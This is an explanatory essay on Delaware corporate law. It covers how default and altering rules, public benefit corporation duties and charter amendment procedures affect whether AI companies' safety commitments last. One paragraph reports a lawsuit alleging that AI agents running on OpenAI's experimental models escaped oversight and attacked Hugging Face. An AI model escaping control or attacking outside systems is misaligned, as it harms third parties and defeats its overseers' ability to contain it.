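# Default rules and the erosion of safety commitments in AI corporate charters

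## What are corporate charters, default rules and mandatory rules?

A corporate charter is the document that legally creates a corporation and sets the basic terms for running it. Founders file it with a state government. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, filed theirs in Delaware, where a charter is legally called a "certificate of incorporation". The charter binds directors and shareholders until they amend it, so founders who want a promise to outlast them often put it in the charter.

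Several companies that build advanced AI have made promises of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Both also give power to people whom investors did not choose. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call these people mission guardians. They know of only one earlier company whose guardians could override investors, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. AI companies have also set up safety committees and published policies on testing dangerous models.

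The people who wrote these protections can usually rewrite them, and so can investors who later gain most of the votes. Whether they do so depends partly on which legal rule applies if nobody chooses one, and on what it takes to choose another. Scholars of contract law have studied both questions since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary commercial deals.

### Default, mandatory and altering rules

No contract covers everything that might happen. When a dispute concerns something the parties left out, a judge has to apply some rule to it. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, observes that even a court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would be applying a rule that incomplete contracts create no obligations.

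A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties replace it with a different term, which is called opting out. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties choose. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner set out this distinction in "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts", a 1989 article that is still influential, though they wrote "immutable" where most later writers use "mandatory".

Lawmakers often set the default to what most parties would have chosen, which is called a majoritarian default. Craswell gives two economic reasons for doing so. Some events are so unlikely that nobody will pay a lawyer to write a clause about them, so the parties will be bound by the default, whatever it is. When a clause would be worth paying for, a well-chosen default saves the parties the expense of writing it. Lawmakers can also choose a penalty default, which one side dislikes, so that this side has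 to raise the issue. Craswell also notes that the case for following the parties' wishes is weaker when their contract affects outsiders. The terms that suit the buyer and seller may then not be the best overall.

In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) gave the name "altering rules" to the conditions that parties must meet to replace a default with another term. An altering rule may require particular words, a vote, notice, a waiting period or somebody's consent.

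If a shopkeeper sells a washing machine and neither side mentions quality, the shopkeeper has by default given a warranty of "merchantability" under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales rules almost every American state has adopted. The warranty means roughly that the machine will do what washing machines ordinarily do. The shopkeeper can opt out by disclaiming merchantability by name or by another permitted route, such as selling the machine "with all faults". The warranty is a default rule, and the requirements for the wording of a disclaimer are an altering rule. The duty to perform the contract in good faith is a mandatory rule, so the shopkeeper cannot disclaim it.

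Corporate law works the same way. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote by default, and changing that requires a term in the charter. Many founders do change it, and the effect can be large. If a company has 800 million ordinary shares and 100 million founders' shares that carry ten votes each, the founders own 11 percent of the stock but cast 56 percent of the votes.

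A rule can also combine a default with a mandatory limit. A Delaware shareholders' meeting needs a quorum, which by default is a majority of the voting shares. The company may set a different figure in its charter or its bylaws (its internal rulebook), but not one below a third.

The burden an altering rule imposes can matter as much as the default itself. Ayres points out that lawmakers who dislike a term, but not enough to ban it, can make opting out of the default laborious. For example, American homeowners who want a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home, must first attend a session with a government-certified counsellor. He calls defaults with deliberately obstructive altering rules "quasi-mandatory" or "sticky". He also asks whether the parties can change the altering rule itself, and for corporate charters they can, but only in one direction.

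### How a Delaware charter changes

The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter requires a charter to contain only a name, an address, a description of the company's stock, the names of the people filing it and a statement of purpose, which can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity". Founders may add almost any other provision about how to run the company, including limits on the powers of directors and shareholders, as long as it does not contradict state law. Even the rule that a board of directors manages the company is a default. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a charter can give some or all of the board's powers to someone else.

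Once investors have paid for stock, the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* subchapter governs any change to the charter. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Shareholders then vote at a special meeting or the next annual meeting. If the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock vote in favour, the company files a certificate with the state and the new text takes effect. Shareholders cannot start this process themselves, and the board can reserve the right to abandon an amendment after shareholders have approved it.

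An amendment needs a majority of all outstanding shares, including those whose owners don't vote. In a company with 900 million shares of one vote each, that means more than 450 million votes. If the holders of only 700 million shares vote, the amendment needs more than 64 percent of the votes cast, because an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. Some minor changes don't need a shareholder vote; a board can normally rename the company by itself. A change of corporate purpose does need one, but it has no special protection. The subchapter lists it among the ordinary things that a company may amend.

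Delaware also has a mandatory rule that matters to anyone trying to make a promise last. If an amendment would damage the powers, preferences or special rights of a class of stock (a group of shares with its own rights), a majority of that class must approve it in a separate vote. The holders have this vote whether or not the charter grants it.

The other concerns supermajorities, which are required votes above one half. Founders may write into the charter that some or all amendments need, say, two thirds of the stock. They may raise the statutory threshold this way, but they have no matching freedom to lower it. A bare majority cannot remove the two-thirds requirement first and then amend the rest, because removing it takes the same two thirds. In the company with 900 million shares, that means 600 million votes, or 86 percent of the votes cast if turnout is again 700 million. A supermajority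 requirement therefore makes the founders' terms harder to change than Delaware law does by default, but it does not make them permanent, since a large enough majority of shareholders, acting with the board, can still change them.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its shareholders. In an ordinary company, those duties can give directors strong legal reasons to put money first. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

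Directors of a PBC have more discretion. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. A PBC board in Twitter's position could have weighed the public's interest.

The duty to balance is loose, however. Section 365(b) provides that directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a PBC's product may have other claims against the company, but cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied the risks of a new model, discussed them and released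 it anyway would nearly always meet this standard.

Damages are also mostly unavailable. A Delaware charter may excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of duty, except for disloyalty, bad faith and a few other cases. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a PBC director who has no conflict of interest and fails to meet the balancing requirement is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for this purpose. Because this rule is a default, founders who want directors to be personally liable for neglecting the mission could opt out of it with one sentence in the charter.

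Only shareholders can bring a suit over the balance, and only if they own enough stock. Section 367 requires 2 percent of the outstanding shares, which several plaintiffs may reach by combining their holdings. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the requirement is either 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a large AI company, listing means that plaintiffs need much less stock. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two percent of a company that size is about $30 billion of stock, which only founders and the largest investors could hold. Since the listing, plaintiffs have needed only $2 million of stock, which a small pension fund or a group of employees could hold.

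Would-be plaintiffs also need to know what the directors have been doing. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, against objectives and standards that the board picks. It doesn't have to show the report to anyone else or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require that. There is little experience of how these rules work under pressure. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among the few listed PBCs, all of them far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholders can also vote to end the company's PBC status.

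### The layers in which a safety promise can sit

A charter is only one of the places where a company might make a safety promise. The table lists these places from hardest to easiest to change.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The officials or private plaintiffs whom the statute names |
| Regulator's condition | The regulator, usually after talks with the company | The regulator, in court if necessary |
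| Corporate charter | The board and then the shareholders | Shareholders |
| Trust or investor agreement | The parties, on the terms they agreed | The parties, and sometimes a trust's beneficiaries |
| Safety framework (the company's own policy on dangerous models) | Executives or the board | Nobody outside, unless a statute obliges the company to follow it |
| Public statement | Whoever speaks for the company | A state attorney general or others with a legal claim, if it misled people |

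The order is rough. An agreement that needs every signatory's consent to change may well outlast a charter that a bare majority can amend.

The founders of Larkspur, an invented AI developer, promise, "We will halt release if a test fails." If a legislature turns those words into a statute, Larkspur's directors and shareholders cannot authorize release after a failed test, even by unanimous vote. They would have to persuade the legislature to repeal the law, in public and over any opposition.

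A regulator might instead require the promise as a condition of approval. Suppose Larkspur began as a charity and wants to restructure, and a state attorney general consents on condition that it keep its test. Larkspur cannot drop the condition on its own, but the attorney general can waive it, or a successor can decline to enforce it. Members of the public who relied on the condition will usually have no say. Still, ties to a regulator can be hard to undo. Fried and Reiter attribute the difficulty of discarding OpenAI's guardians to its origins as a nonprofit, which Delaware and California continue to regulate.

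If Larkspur's charter only names "the safe development of AI" as the public benefit, a failed safety test is just one of the things directors must balance. The charter would be much stronger if it flatly prohibited the company from releasing any model that a named outside laboratory has found to fail a named test. Delaware law permits such a prohibition, because section 102(d) of the Delaware Code lets most charter terms depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", provided the charter explicitly states how those facts operate.

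The same subsection also permits a much weaker version, because the "body" can be the corporation itself. If Larkspur's charter forbids the release of models that fail "the company's current safety test", staff can change what the promise requires at any time by rewriting the test, without amending the charter.

A flat prohibition may also be easier to enforce. As worded, the ownership threshold in section 367 of the Delaware Code applies to suits over the balancing duty. A shareholder who sued Larkspur for breaking an outright ban in its charter would therefore seem not to need 2 percent, or $2 million, of the stock.

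Larkspur's founders might worry that later shareholders will remove the ban. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change it would help. They could also create a special class of stock with a veto over any change to the ban, and give it to people who have no financial stake in a release. The holders would have to agree to any amendment removing the veto, because it would damage the special rights of their class. Without such a class, the mandatory class vote doesn't protect the ban, because a rule about releasing models is not a right attached to anyone's shares.

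The founders could put the promise in a contract instead of the charter. Investors might agree in writing to back a halt, or shareholders might transfer their stock to a trustee who votes it on terms they set, as section 218 of the Delaware Code allows. The parties who can enforce such an agreement can also agree to waive it. In an investor agreement, those with the right to insist on a halt are often the ones who would profit from a release. Ben & Jerry's shows the limits of such a contract. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's "social mission". A fight between those directors and Unilever began in 2021, after the directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling in perpetuity. Fried and Reiter count three legal proceedings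 between the two sides.

If Larkspur put the promise only in its safety framework, its executives could delete it without a shareholder vote or a filing in Delaware. Employees might object or resign, and journalists might notice the change, but nobody outside the company would have a right to stop it unless a statute required the company to follow its framework.

Lastly, Larkspur's chief executive might just announce the promise in an interview. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. The "Charter" that OpenAI published in 2018 also belongs in this layer. It is a policy statement, and OpenAI could revise it without any of the steps that Delaware requires for amending a corporate charter.

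Public statements expose a company to legal action by officials who own no stock, a risk that charters mostly lack. In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Among other things, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If Larkspur announced its promise, failed the test and quietly released the model, an attorney general could bring a similar claim. That claim would be much harder to make if Larkspur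 first announced that it had dropped the promise.

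## Why do default rules persist when companies are free to change them?

Founders can write almost any rule into a Delaware charter, but public companies seldom use this freedom. *Corporation and Contract* (Hansmann, 2006) describes the typical public company's charter as a few pages long, with very little of interest in it. Charters that depart from the default rules usually adopt a familiar alternative, such as a class of shares with extra votes. Small private companies, by contrast, often have long charters that lawyers have tailored to their owners.

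This pattern is puzzling if companies can easily opt out. In 1990 the legal scholar Bernard Black suggested that state corporate law might be trivial, because companies could replace nearly all of it. If he was right, it would hardly matter whether the law made a safety protection the default or left founders to add it.

### Drafting costs and status quo bias

The most common explanation, that lawyers charge for writing new terms, does not fit the pattern of which companies customise their charters. A clause that costs $50,000 to draft takes 5 percent of the value of a $1 million company and 0.005 percent of the value of a $1 billion one, so large companies should customise the most, but small companies are the ones with tailored charters. Hansmann disputes a variant of this explanation, that nobody will pay to invent a clause that rivals can copy for free. In the bond market, lawyers regularly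 devise new terms although anyone can copy them, and a single contract may run to hundreds of pages.

Default rules may also persist because people come to prefer whatever the default is. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested this on 151 first-year law students. Each played the lawyer for a delivery company that was negotiating with a catalogue retailer. One scenario concerned whether the delivery company would pay for all losses caused by late packages or only for those it could have foreseen. Korobkin told the students that full liability would probably add between nothing and $10 to the cost of each package. On average, they wanted at least $6.96 a package to give up limited liability when it was the default, but would pay at most $4.46 to get it when full liability was the default.

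Both figures are prices for the same protection, so the default accounts for the gap. Korobkin calculated that if the lawyers on both sides had this bias, they would agree to replace the default in just under 30 percent of pairings, compared with about half if they did not. In a second scenario, about deliveries that become impossible, he gave the students no estimate of the costs. Students who had the favourable term by default wanted $302,000 to give it up, while students who lacked it offered $78,000. Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, found a similar effect when he surveyed law students about vacation time.

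These students had no money at stake and did not bargain with anyone. In an earlier experiment by Stewart Schwab, students negotiated a labour contract, and the default made little difference. Teams agreed to let management relocate work 57 percent of the time when that was the default and 52 percent when it was not, a gap that chance could easily explain. But Schwab had told each negotiator exactly how many points every outcome was worth, and Korobkin suspects that the bias requires some uncertainty about what a term will cost. The cost of a promise to halt the release of an AI model would be very uncertain, since nobody can know in advance how often the promise will apply or how much revenue the company will forgo.

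### Standard terms and long-lived companies

Michael Klausner argued in 1995 that a charter term, like a telephone, becomes more useful as more people have it. Courts will have ruled on what a common term means, lawyers can advise on it cheaply, and investors know how to value it. Economists call these benefits network effects. Larkspur's founders considered a ban on releasing any model that fails a named laboratory's test. The ban would have none of these benefits, because no court has decided what the clause means and each investor's lawyers would have to study it from scratch. Larkspur might reasonably settle for a standard term that suits it less well. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, by Kahan and Klausner, adds that companies may also stay with established terms because of herd behaviour and cognitive biases.

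Some evidence suggests that shareholders like uniformity. *Proxy Access and Optimal Standardization in Corporate Governance* (Steel, 2017) examines proxy access, the right of shareholders to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. After a federal court struck down a uniform national rule in 2011, investors had to ask for this right one company at a time. The terms still converged, although critics of the rule had predicted that they would vary by company, and proposals with standard terms won significantly more votes. Steel's explanation is that an investor with stakes in many companies does not want to learn a different procedure for each.

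Still, investors will buy shares in companies with unusual charters. Hansmann cites United Air Lines, which gave its employees majority voting control in 1994 through a complex arrangement of share classes and board committees. Its stock was a Wall Street favourite for several years. Anthropic's mission guardians did not put investors off either. Hansmann also doubts that network effects explain why companies take their standard terms from the state, because bond issuers take theirs from privately written forms.

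His own explanation starts from how long public companies last. A charter that suits a company today may not suit it in forty years, and there is no good way to revise it. If amendment is hard, bad terms stay and minorities can hold out for payment, but if it is easy, managers or a shareholder majority can take advantage of everyone else. A company that keeps the statutory default avoids the problem, because the legislature and the courts will update the rule for it. Delaware, for example, required two thirds of the shares to approve a merger until 1963, when the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority. Companies that had relied on the default got the new rule automatically, while a company with the old rule in its own charter would have needed a two-thirds vote to remove it.

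On this account, the companies that customise their charters should be those with few owners, who can renegotiate among themselves, or those that will not last long. Hansmann finds roughly this pattern. Start-ups backed by venture capital have elaborate charters, and they tend to dissolve or reorganise along conventional lines before the terms become outdated. Even United's terms were set to expire within twenty years. An AI company with an unusual safety charter fits the pattern while it is private, but once it lists, it joins a group of companies that normally have plain charters.

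Founders who want a safety commitment to last may prefer rigid terms to the flexibility that Hansmann describes. If they rely on Delaware's statutory duties for public benefit corporations, the legislature can weaken those duties without their consent. Hansmann notes that courts and legislatures defer much more to terms that a company wrote itself, which makes those terms more rigid.

### Control of the agenda

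Habit, network effects and the wish for flexibility should all keep a default in place whether it favours managers or shareholders. The amendment procedure, however, gives directors an advantage, because only the board can propose a charter amendment and directors can therefore keep a rule they like by doing nothing. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002) built a theory of default rules on this veto in *Optimal Defaults for Corporate Law Evolution*.

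They imagine lawmakers who must choose between two rules for existing public companies. Rule A leaves managers free, and rule B restricts them. The lawmakers see a 55 percent chance that A is better for shareholders and a 45 percent chance that B is. Living under the wrong rule would cost shareholders 100 units, perhaps millions of dollars, and amending the charter would cost 10.

Suppose the lawmakers choose A, and it is the wrong rule. Shareholders would gain 90 by switching to B, after paying for the amendment. But say the directors own 1 percent of the stock, and their freedom under A is worth 5 to them personally. Switching would bring them 0.9 as shareholders and cost them 5 as managers. They never propose it, and the shareholders lose the full 100. (Directors who owned 10 percent would gain 9 and lose 5, so they would go ahead.)

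Now suppose the lawmakers wrongly choose B. Shareholders would again gain 90 by switching, but this time the directors would gain 0.9 on their stock and another 5 from their new freedom. So they propose the amendment, the shareholders approve it, and the lawmakers' mistake costs 10 instead of 100.

The expected cost of choosing A is therefore 0.45 × 100, or 45, while that of choosing B is 0.55 × 10, or 5.5. B is the better default even though A is more likely to be the better rule. Under the approach Bebchuk and Hamdani call "reversible defaults," lawmakers who are in doubt should pick the rule that managers will be willing to help undo.

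In general, let *p* be the probability that B is the better rule, *L* the loss from living under the wrong one, and *C* the cost of an amendment. The expected cost is *pL* if A is the default and (1 − *p*)*C* if B is, so B is the better default whenever *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). In the example, this threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent. If an amendment cost 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to a third. A burdensome altering rule therefore weakens the case for a strict default, because mistakes become more expensive to reverse.

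The argument applies mainly to companies that are already public. Founders who are about to sell shares have a reason to replace a bad default, since buyers will pay less for a company with bad rules. The argument also does not hold where shareholders can opt out by amending the bylaws without the board, because lawmakers can then choose the rule they think best. Enriques, Gilson and Pacces (2014) later proposed separate takeover defaults for newly public and existing companies, with newly public companies starting under rules that favour minority shareholders.

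Investors can sometimes overcome the veto. Pennsylvania once passed a law against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company over its board's objections. Many people thought the law was extreme. Because it protected managers, boards might have been expected to keep it, but large investors pressed them so hard that most Pennsylvania companies opted out.

Most AI safety terms resemble rule B because they restrict what managers may do. If such a term began to cost shareholders money, directors would have strong reason to propose removing it. A clause that lets executives rewrite the company's safety test resembles rule A and should be much more durable. The directors' veto would stop investors from putting repeal of a safety term to a vote, but only if the directors wanted to keep the term, for instance because mission guardians had chosen most of them.

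### Listokin's study of takeover laws

In the 1980s, American states ran something close to an experiment on these theories. Some hostile bidders offered a high price for the first batch of shares and a lower one for the rest, which pressured shareholders to sell early. "Fair price" laws discouraged such offers. In Connecticut, a bidder who did not pay a fair price for every share needed the board's recommendation, the votes of 80 percent of all shares, and the votes of two thirds of the shares it did not own. Managers had reason to like these laws, which made it harder for a bidder to replace them.

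Twenty-seven states passed fair price laws between 1983 and 1991. Three made the protection mandatory. Twenty-three made it the default but let companies opt out, ten by charter amendment and thirteen by bylaw. Georgia's law applied only to companies that opted in. Legal scholars call this kind of optional, ready-made term a menu. In states without a fair price law, companies had no statutory text to adopt, but they could write a similar clause themselves.

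Listokin (2009), in *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?*, compared companies under these regimes. He drew on a database of corporate charters kept by the Investor Responsibility Research Center, and also examined two other kinds of takeover law. "Business combination" laws bar a successful bidder from certain mergers with the company it has acquired, and "control share" laws require a shareholder vote on the acquisition of control. A 2005 draft of the study, which Hansmann reproduces in part, gives these rates for fair price protection:

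| State law | Rule if the company does nothing | Protected, all companies | Protected, newly public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out statute (23 states) | Protection | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Opt-in menu (Georgia) | No protection | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| No statute | No protection | 20.4% | 9.5% |

When the default protected management, only 1.6 percent of companies gave up the protection. In Georgia, where the default favoured investors, 56.4 percent replaced it. Listokin concludes that companies are considerably less likely to change defaults that favour management than defaults that favour investors. Status quo bias alone would not explain this difference.

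The board's veto cannot be the whole explanation either. Newly public companies had just written their charters with no board to block them, so Bebchuk and Hamdani's theory implies that the default should have mattered little. Yet Ayres (2006), in *Menus Matter*, reports Listokin's estimate that a newly public company in Georgia was 37 percentage points less likely to have the protection than a similar company in an opt-out state. Founders often go on to manage the company, which may explain why so few companies in opt-out states gave the protection up, but not why 43 percent of new Georgia companies went without it. Inertia or the pull of standard terms probably contributed to that.

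Adoption rates also differed between Georgia and the states without a statute, even though the default was the same in both. Listokin's explanation is that the menu saved companies the cost of drafting and updating a clause. Ayres thinks that a legislature makes an option more acceptable by listing it. Häusermann (2012), in *The Case Against Statutory Menus in Corporate Law*, suggests that companies wanted assurance that courts would enforce the clause against a hostile bidder. Hansmann thinks the gap supports his own theory, because the legislature can update a statutory clause but only the company can update a private one. The adoption rates are not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

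The effect of the menu is also less certain than the table suggests. Häusermann reports that in the published version, after Listokin controlled for differences between companies, the rates were 40 percent in Georgia and 28 percent in states without a statute. The gap is 12 points, compared with 36 in the raw figures, and it depends on a single state. If menus do work, Delaware's PBC statute may have helped AI companies adopt public missions, because it is a menu and founders who choose it need not invent their own legal form.

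### Does persistence show that a default is good?

Some economists and lawyers interpret the evidence more optimistically. The contractarian theory, which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel did most to develop, treats a public company as a contract between its managers and its shareholders. Founders get a better price for their stock if they offer good terms, so they will replace any default that makes the company less valuable. Investors also know from the start that only the board can propose amendments, and they pay accordingly. A default that persists is therefore probably worth keeping.

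Klausner argues in *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law* that a prediction of the theory failed. Easterbrook and Fischel expected companies with different needs to write different contracts, but public companies' charters turned out to be "plain vanilla". Companies differ mainly in matters such as executive pay and board committees, which managers have mostly kept out of the charter and can change without a shareholder vote. Klausner allows that the risk of a lower share price or a damaged reputation may keep managers from dropping these practices. An AI company's safety framework usually depends on the same pressures.

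Listokin's 37-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that terms survive because they are good, since similar companies should then end up with the same term whichever default they start with. A contractarian can reply that the stakes were too small for anyone to bother changing the default. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) gives this reply some support. Boards already had a stronger defence, the "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for a hostile bidder to buy control and which directors can adopt without a shareholder vote. The standard takeover laws added little to it, so shareholders lost little by leaving them alone. In Pennsylvania, where the stakes were higher, most companies did opt out. Listokin's figures are therefore good evidence that defaults persist when the stakes are small, but weaker evidence about terms that cost a company billions.

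A sharper test would keep the default the same and vary who can change it. Listokin points out in *If you Give Shareholders Power, do they Use it?* that the states also provided this test, because they differed in how far shareholders could opt out of takeover protection without the board's agreement. If shareholders opt out where they can act alone, and companies elsewhere do not, the board's veto is probably why the default persists elsewhere. If hardly anyone opts out anywhere, shareholders are either content with the default or not paying attention.

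The fair price figures somewhat favor the second result. Thirteen of the twenty-three opt-out states let companies opt out through their bylaws, yet only 1.6 percent of companies across all twenty-three states did so by any route. But some of those bylaw routes were barely usable in practice. Maryland, for example, required approval from 80 percent of all outstanding shares. In two samples of shareholder votes that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite, about 14 and 19 percent of shares went unvoted. At those rates, approval would require about 93 or 99 percent of the votes cast.

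Votes on other matters can reveal what shareholders want, and the history of classified boards supports Bebchuk and Hamdani. A company with a classified board elects only some of its directors each year, usually a third, so a bidder needs two annual elections to win a majority. This was a mild defence until about 1990, when Delaware's courts made clear that a board could keep a poison pill in place for as long as it held office, which made the combination formidable. Large investors, who had readily approved classified boards in the 1980s, stopped doing so, and boards' proposals to adopt them fell from 90 in 1988 to nine in 1998. Non-binding resolutions to abolish existing ones began to attract substantial support. But shareholders could not amend the charters on their own, and companies that had classified their boards years earlier now had a much stronger defence than anyone had voted for.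 The fact that these companies kept their classified boards is therefore poor evidence that their shareholders wanted them.

Bebchuk and Hamdani disagree with the contractarians about whether shareholders get the rules they want, but both sides judge a rule by what it does for shareholders. A safety term may be meant to protect people who own no stock, and if it proves expensive, directors and shareholders can agree to remove it.

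## When do companies opt out of rules that protect others?

Companies leave many defaults alone for decades, but they have discarded some protective rules soon after lawmakers let them. Most of the examples come from Delaware. Companies there have excused careless directors from paying damages, let directors keep business opportunities for themselves and, in partnerships and limited liability companies, abolished managers' duties almost entirely. A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation, and it now needs a smaller vote to do so.

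### Liability for careless directors

In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive had suggested the price of $55 a share, and the directors had no written analysis of it. The offer was well above the market price, but shareholders sued, and in 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that the directors had been grossly negligent and could be personally liable.

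In 1986, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its corporate code, which lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. The duty of care remains, so shareholders can still ask a court to block a careless decision. Liability is still the default, so an existing company that wants the waiver has to amend its charter.

Brown and Gopalan (2009), in *Opting Only in*, found that all but one of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, had a liability waiver. The clauses were very similar, and in effect they waived liability as far as the law permitted. By then every state allowed some form of waiver. Brown and Gopalan doubt that *Van Gorkom* was the real reason for these laws. They think the aim was to pass some of the cost of directors' liability insurance on to shareholders.

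Brown and Gopalan also argue that nobody bargained over the waivers, because some shareholders would otherwise have refused them and others would have insisted on exceptions. Managers draft the proposal, choose when to hold the vote and can spend the company's money on winning it, and shareholders who later regret the waiver usually cannot start a repeal. But the waivers might instead be uniform because shareholders in every large company want directors who aren't afraid to take risks. Brown and Gopalan accept that this is possible, but say that somebody would have to show it. In their own study they counted clauses and did not measure whether shareholders gained or lost from them.

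A few months before Delaware let companies waive directors' liability for carelessness, Indiana had adopted the opposite default. Its directors owed no damages for carelessness unless the company chose to restore liability. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that boards propose only the changes they like. If so, directors should end up protected in both states, because a Delaware board will ask for the waiver and an Indiana board has no reason to ask for liability.

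In 2022 Delaware extended section 102(b)(7) to senior officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. Unlike the rule for directors, the extension covers only claims that shareholders bring for their own losses, not claims on behalf of the company. Many public companies have since amended their charters to use it. Fox and Snap, two of the early ones, were sued by holders of their non-voting shares, who argued that they were losing a right to sue officers and should have had a separate class vote. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them because the right to sue was not specific to their class, which means the mandatory class vote doesn't protect rights that all shareholders have in common.

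A charter cannot, however, excuse directors from damages for disloyalty, such as enriching themselves at the company's expense. Manesh explains in *What is the Practical Importance of Default Rules under Delaware LLC and LP Law?* that a Delaware corporation also cannot abolish the duty of loyalty or exempt every deal in which insiders have a personal interest from a court's review of its fairness.

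Shareholders can give up more rights by individual agreement than a charter can take from them. In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich*, a 2023 opinion available on Justia, a Delaware judge considered a promise by investors not to sue over a future sale of their company, even for disloyalty. He declined to void the promise entirely but would not let it shield intentional wrongdoing. A start-up with a dozen investors could collect such promises from all of them, but a listed company with millions of shareholders could not.

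### Business opportunities

Delaware has allowed one large exception to the duty of loyalty. The corporate opportunities doctrine normally requires directors and officers to offer the company any new business prospect in its field before they pursue it themselves. This is awkward for investors who sit on several boards. When the online lender Prosper Marketplace filed to sell securities to the public in 2007, most of its directors were outsiders from financial firms. These four outsiders held at least fourteen other directorships, including one at another online marketplace. If one of them had heard about a promising lending business, it would have been hard to say which company had first claim to it.

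Prosper's charter addressed this problem by waiving the doctrine for directors who were not employees. Such clauses were once legally risky. In 1989 a Delaware court let a lawsuit proceed because a similar clause might have unlawfully limited directors' liability for disloyalty. In 2000 the legislature removed most of the doubt with section 122(17), which lets a company renounce its interest in specified opportunities, or classes of them, in its charter or by a board decision. The altering rule is light because a board can act without a shareholder vote. However, courts give the board's decision their usual deference only if it is free of conflicts of interest.

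Rauterberg and Talley (2017), in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, showed that many companies had used the new freedom, although early commentators thought few had. They searched more than 21 million securities filings, dating from 1995 to March 2016, for sentences that mentioned both business opportunities and waiving or renouncing them. The search produced 10,682 candidates. Research assistants read a random thousand and found 628 genuine disclosures from 427 companies. Their readings were used to train a machine-learning classifier, which agreed with the human coding 93.5 percent of the time. Across all the candidates, the classifier identified 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 companies, most of them public.

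Companies adopted waivers slowly until about 2003 and then quickly, with disclosures passing 1,000 a year by 2014. About 81 percent of the disclosures in the hand-coded sample concerned waivers in charters, which take a shareholder vote to undo. Some 36 percent of the waivers purported to give up all opportunities, 48 percent gave up everything outside a reserved category, and only 17 percent were limited to specified kinds of opportunity, which is how the statute is worded. Manesh reads Delaware law as forbidding companies to abandon the corporate opportunity doctrine altogether, so the broadest waivers might not survive a challenge.

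The main argument for the law concerned outside investors, but the waivers also covered other people. Seventy-two percent of the waivers covered directors, and 49 percent covered officers, who usually work for the company full time. The software company NetSuite released Larry Ellison, its majority shareholder, from any duty to bring it business opportunities. Ellison also led Oracle, a much larger software company, which bought NetSuite for $9.3 billion in 2016.

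The median company that adopted a waiver was larger and more profitable than the median public company, although Rauterberg and Talley had expected to find the waivers at badly run companies. They also ran an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. They used three time windows and four pricing models, and all twelve estimates were positive, ranging from about 0.5 to 1.75 percent. Five were statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

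These results are weaker than they look. The event study could include only companies with a trading history, which left 81. Almost half of all disclosures came in documents for a company's first sale of shares to the public, so the study reveals little about the most common setting for a waiver. Companies also tended to disclose waivers along with other news, such as a restructuring or a major new investor, and that news may have moved the price. Rauterberg and Talley reply that investors might have refused the deal without the waiver, in which case part of any price gain would be due to the waiver. That is plausible for a venture-backed company like Prosper, but their data cannot show how often it is true.

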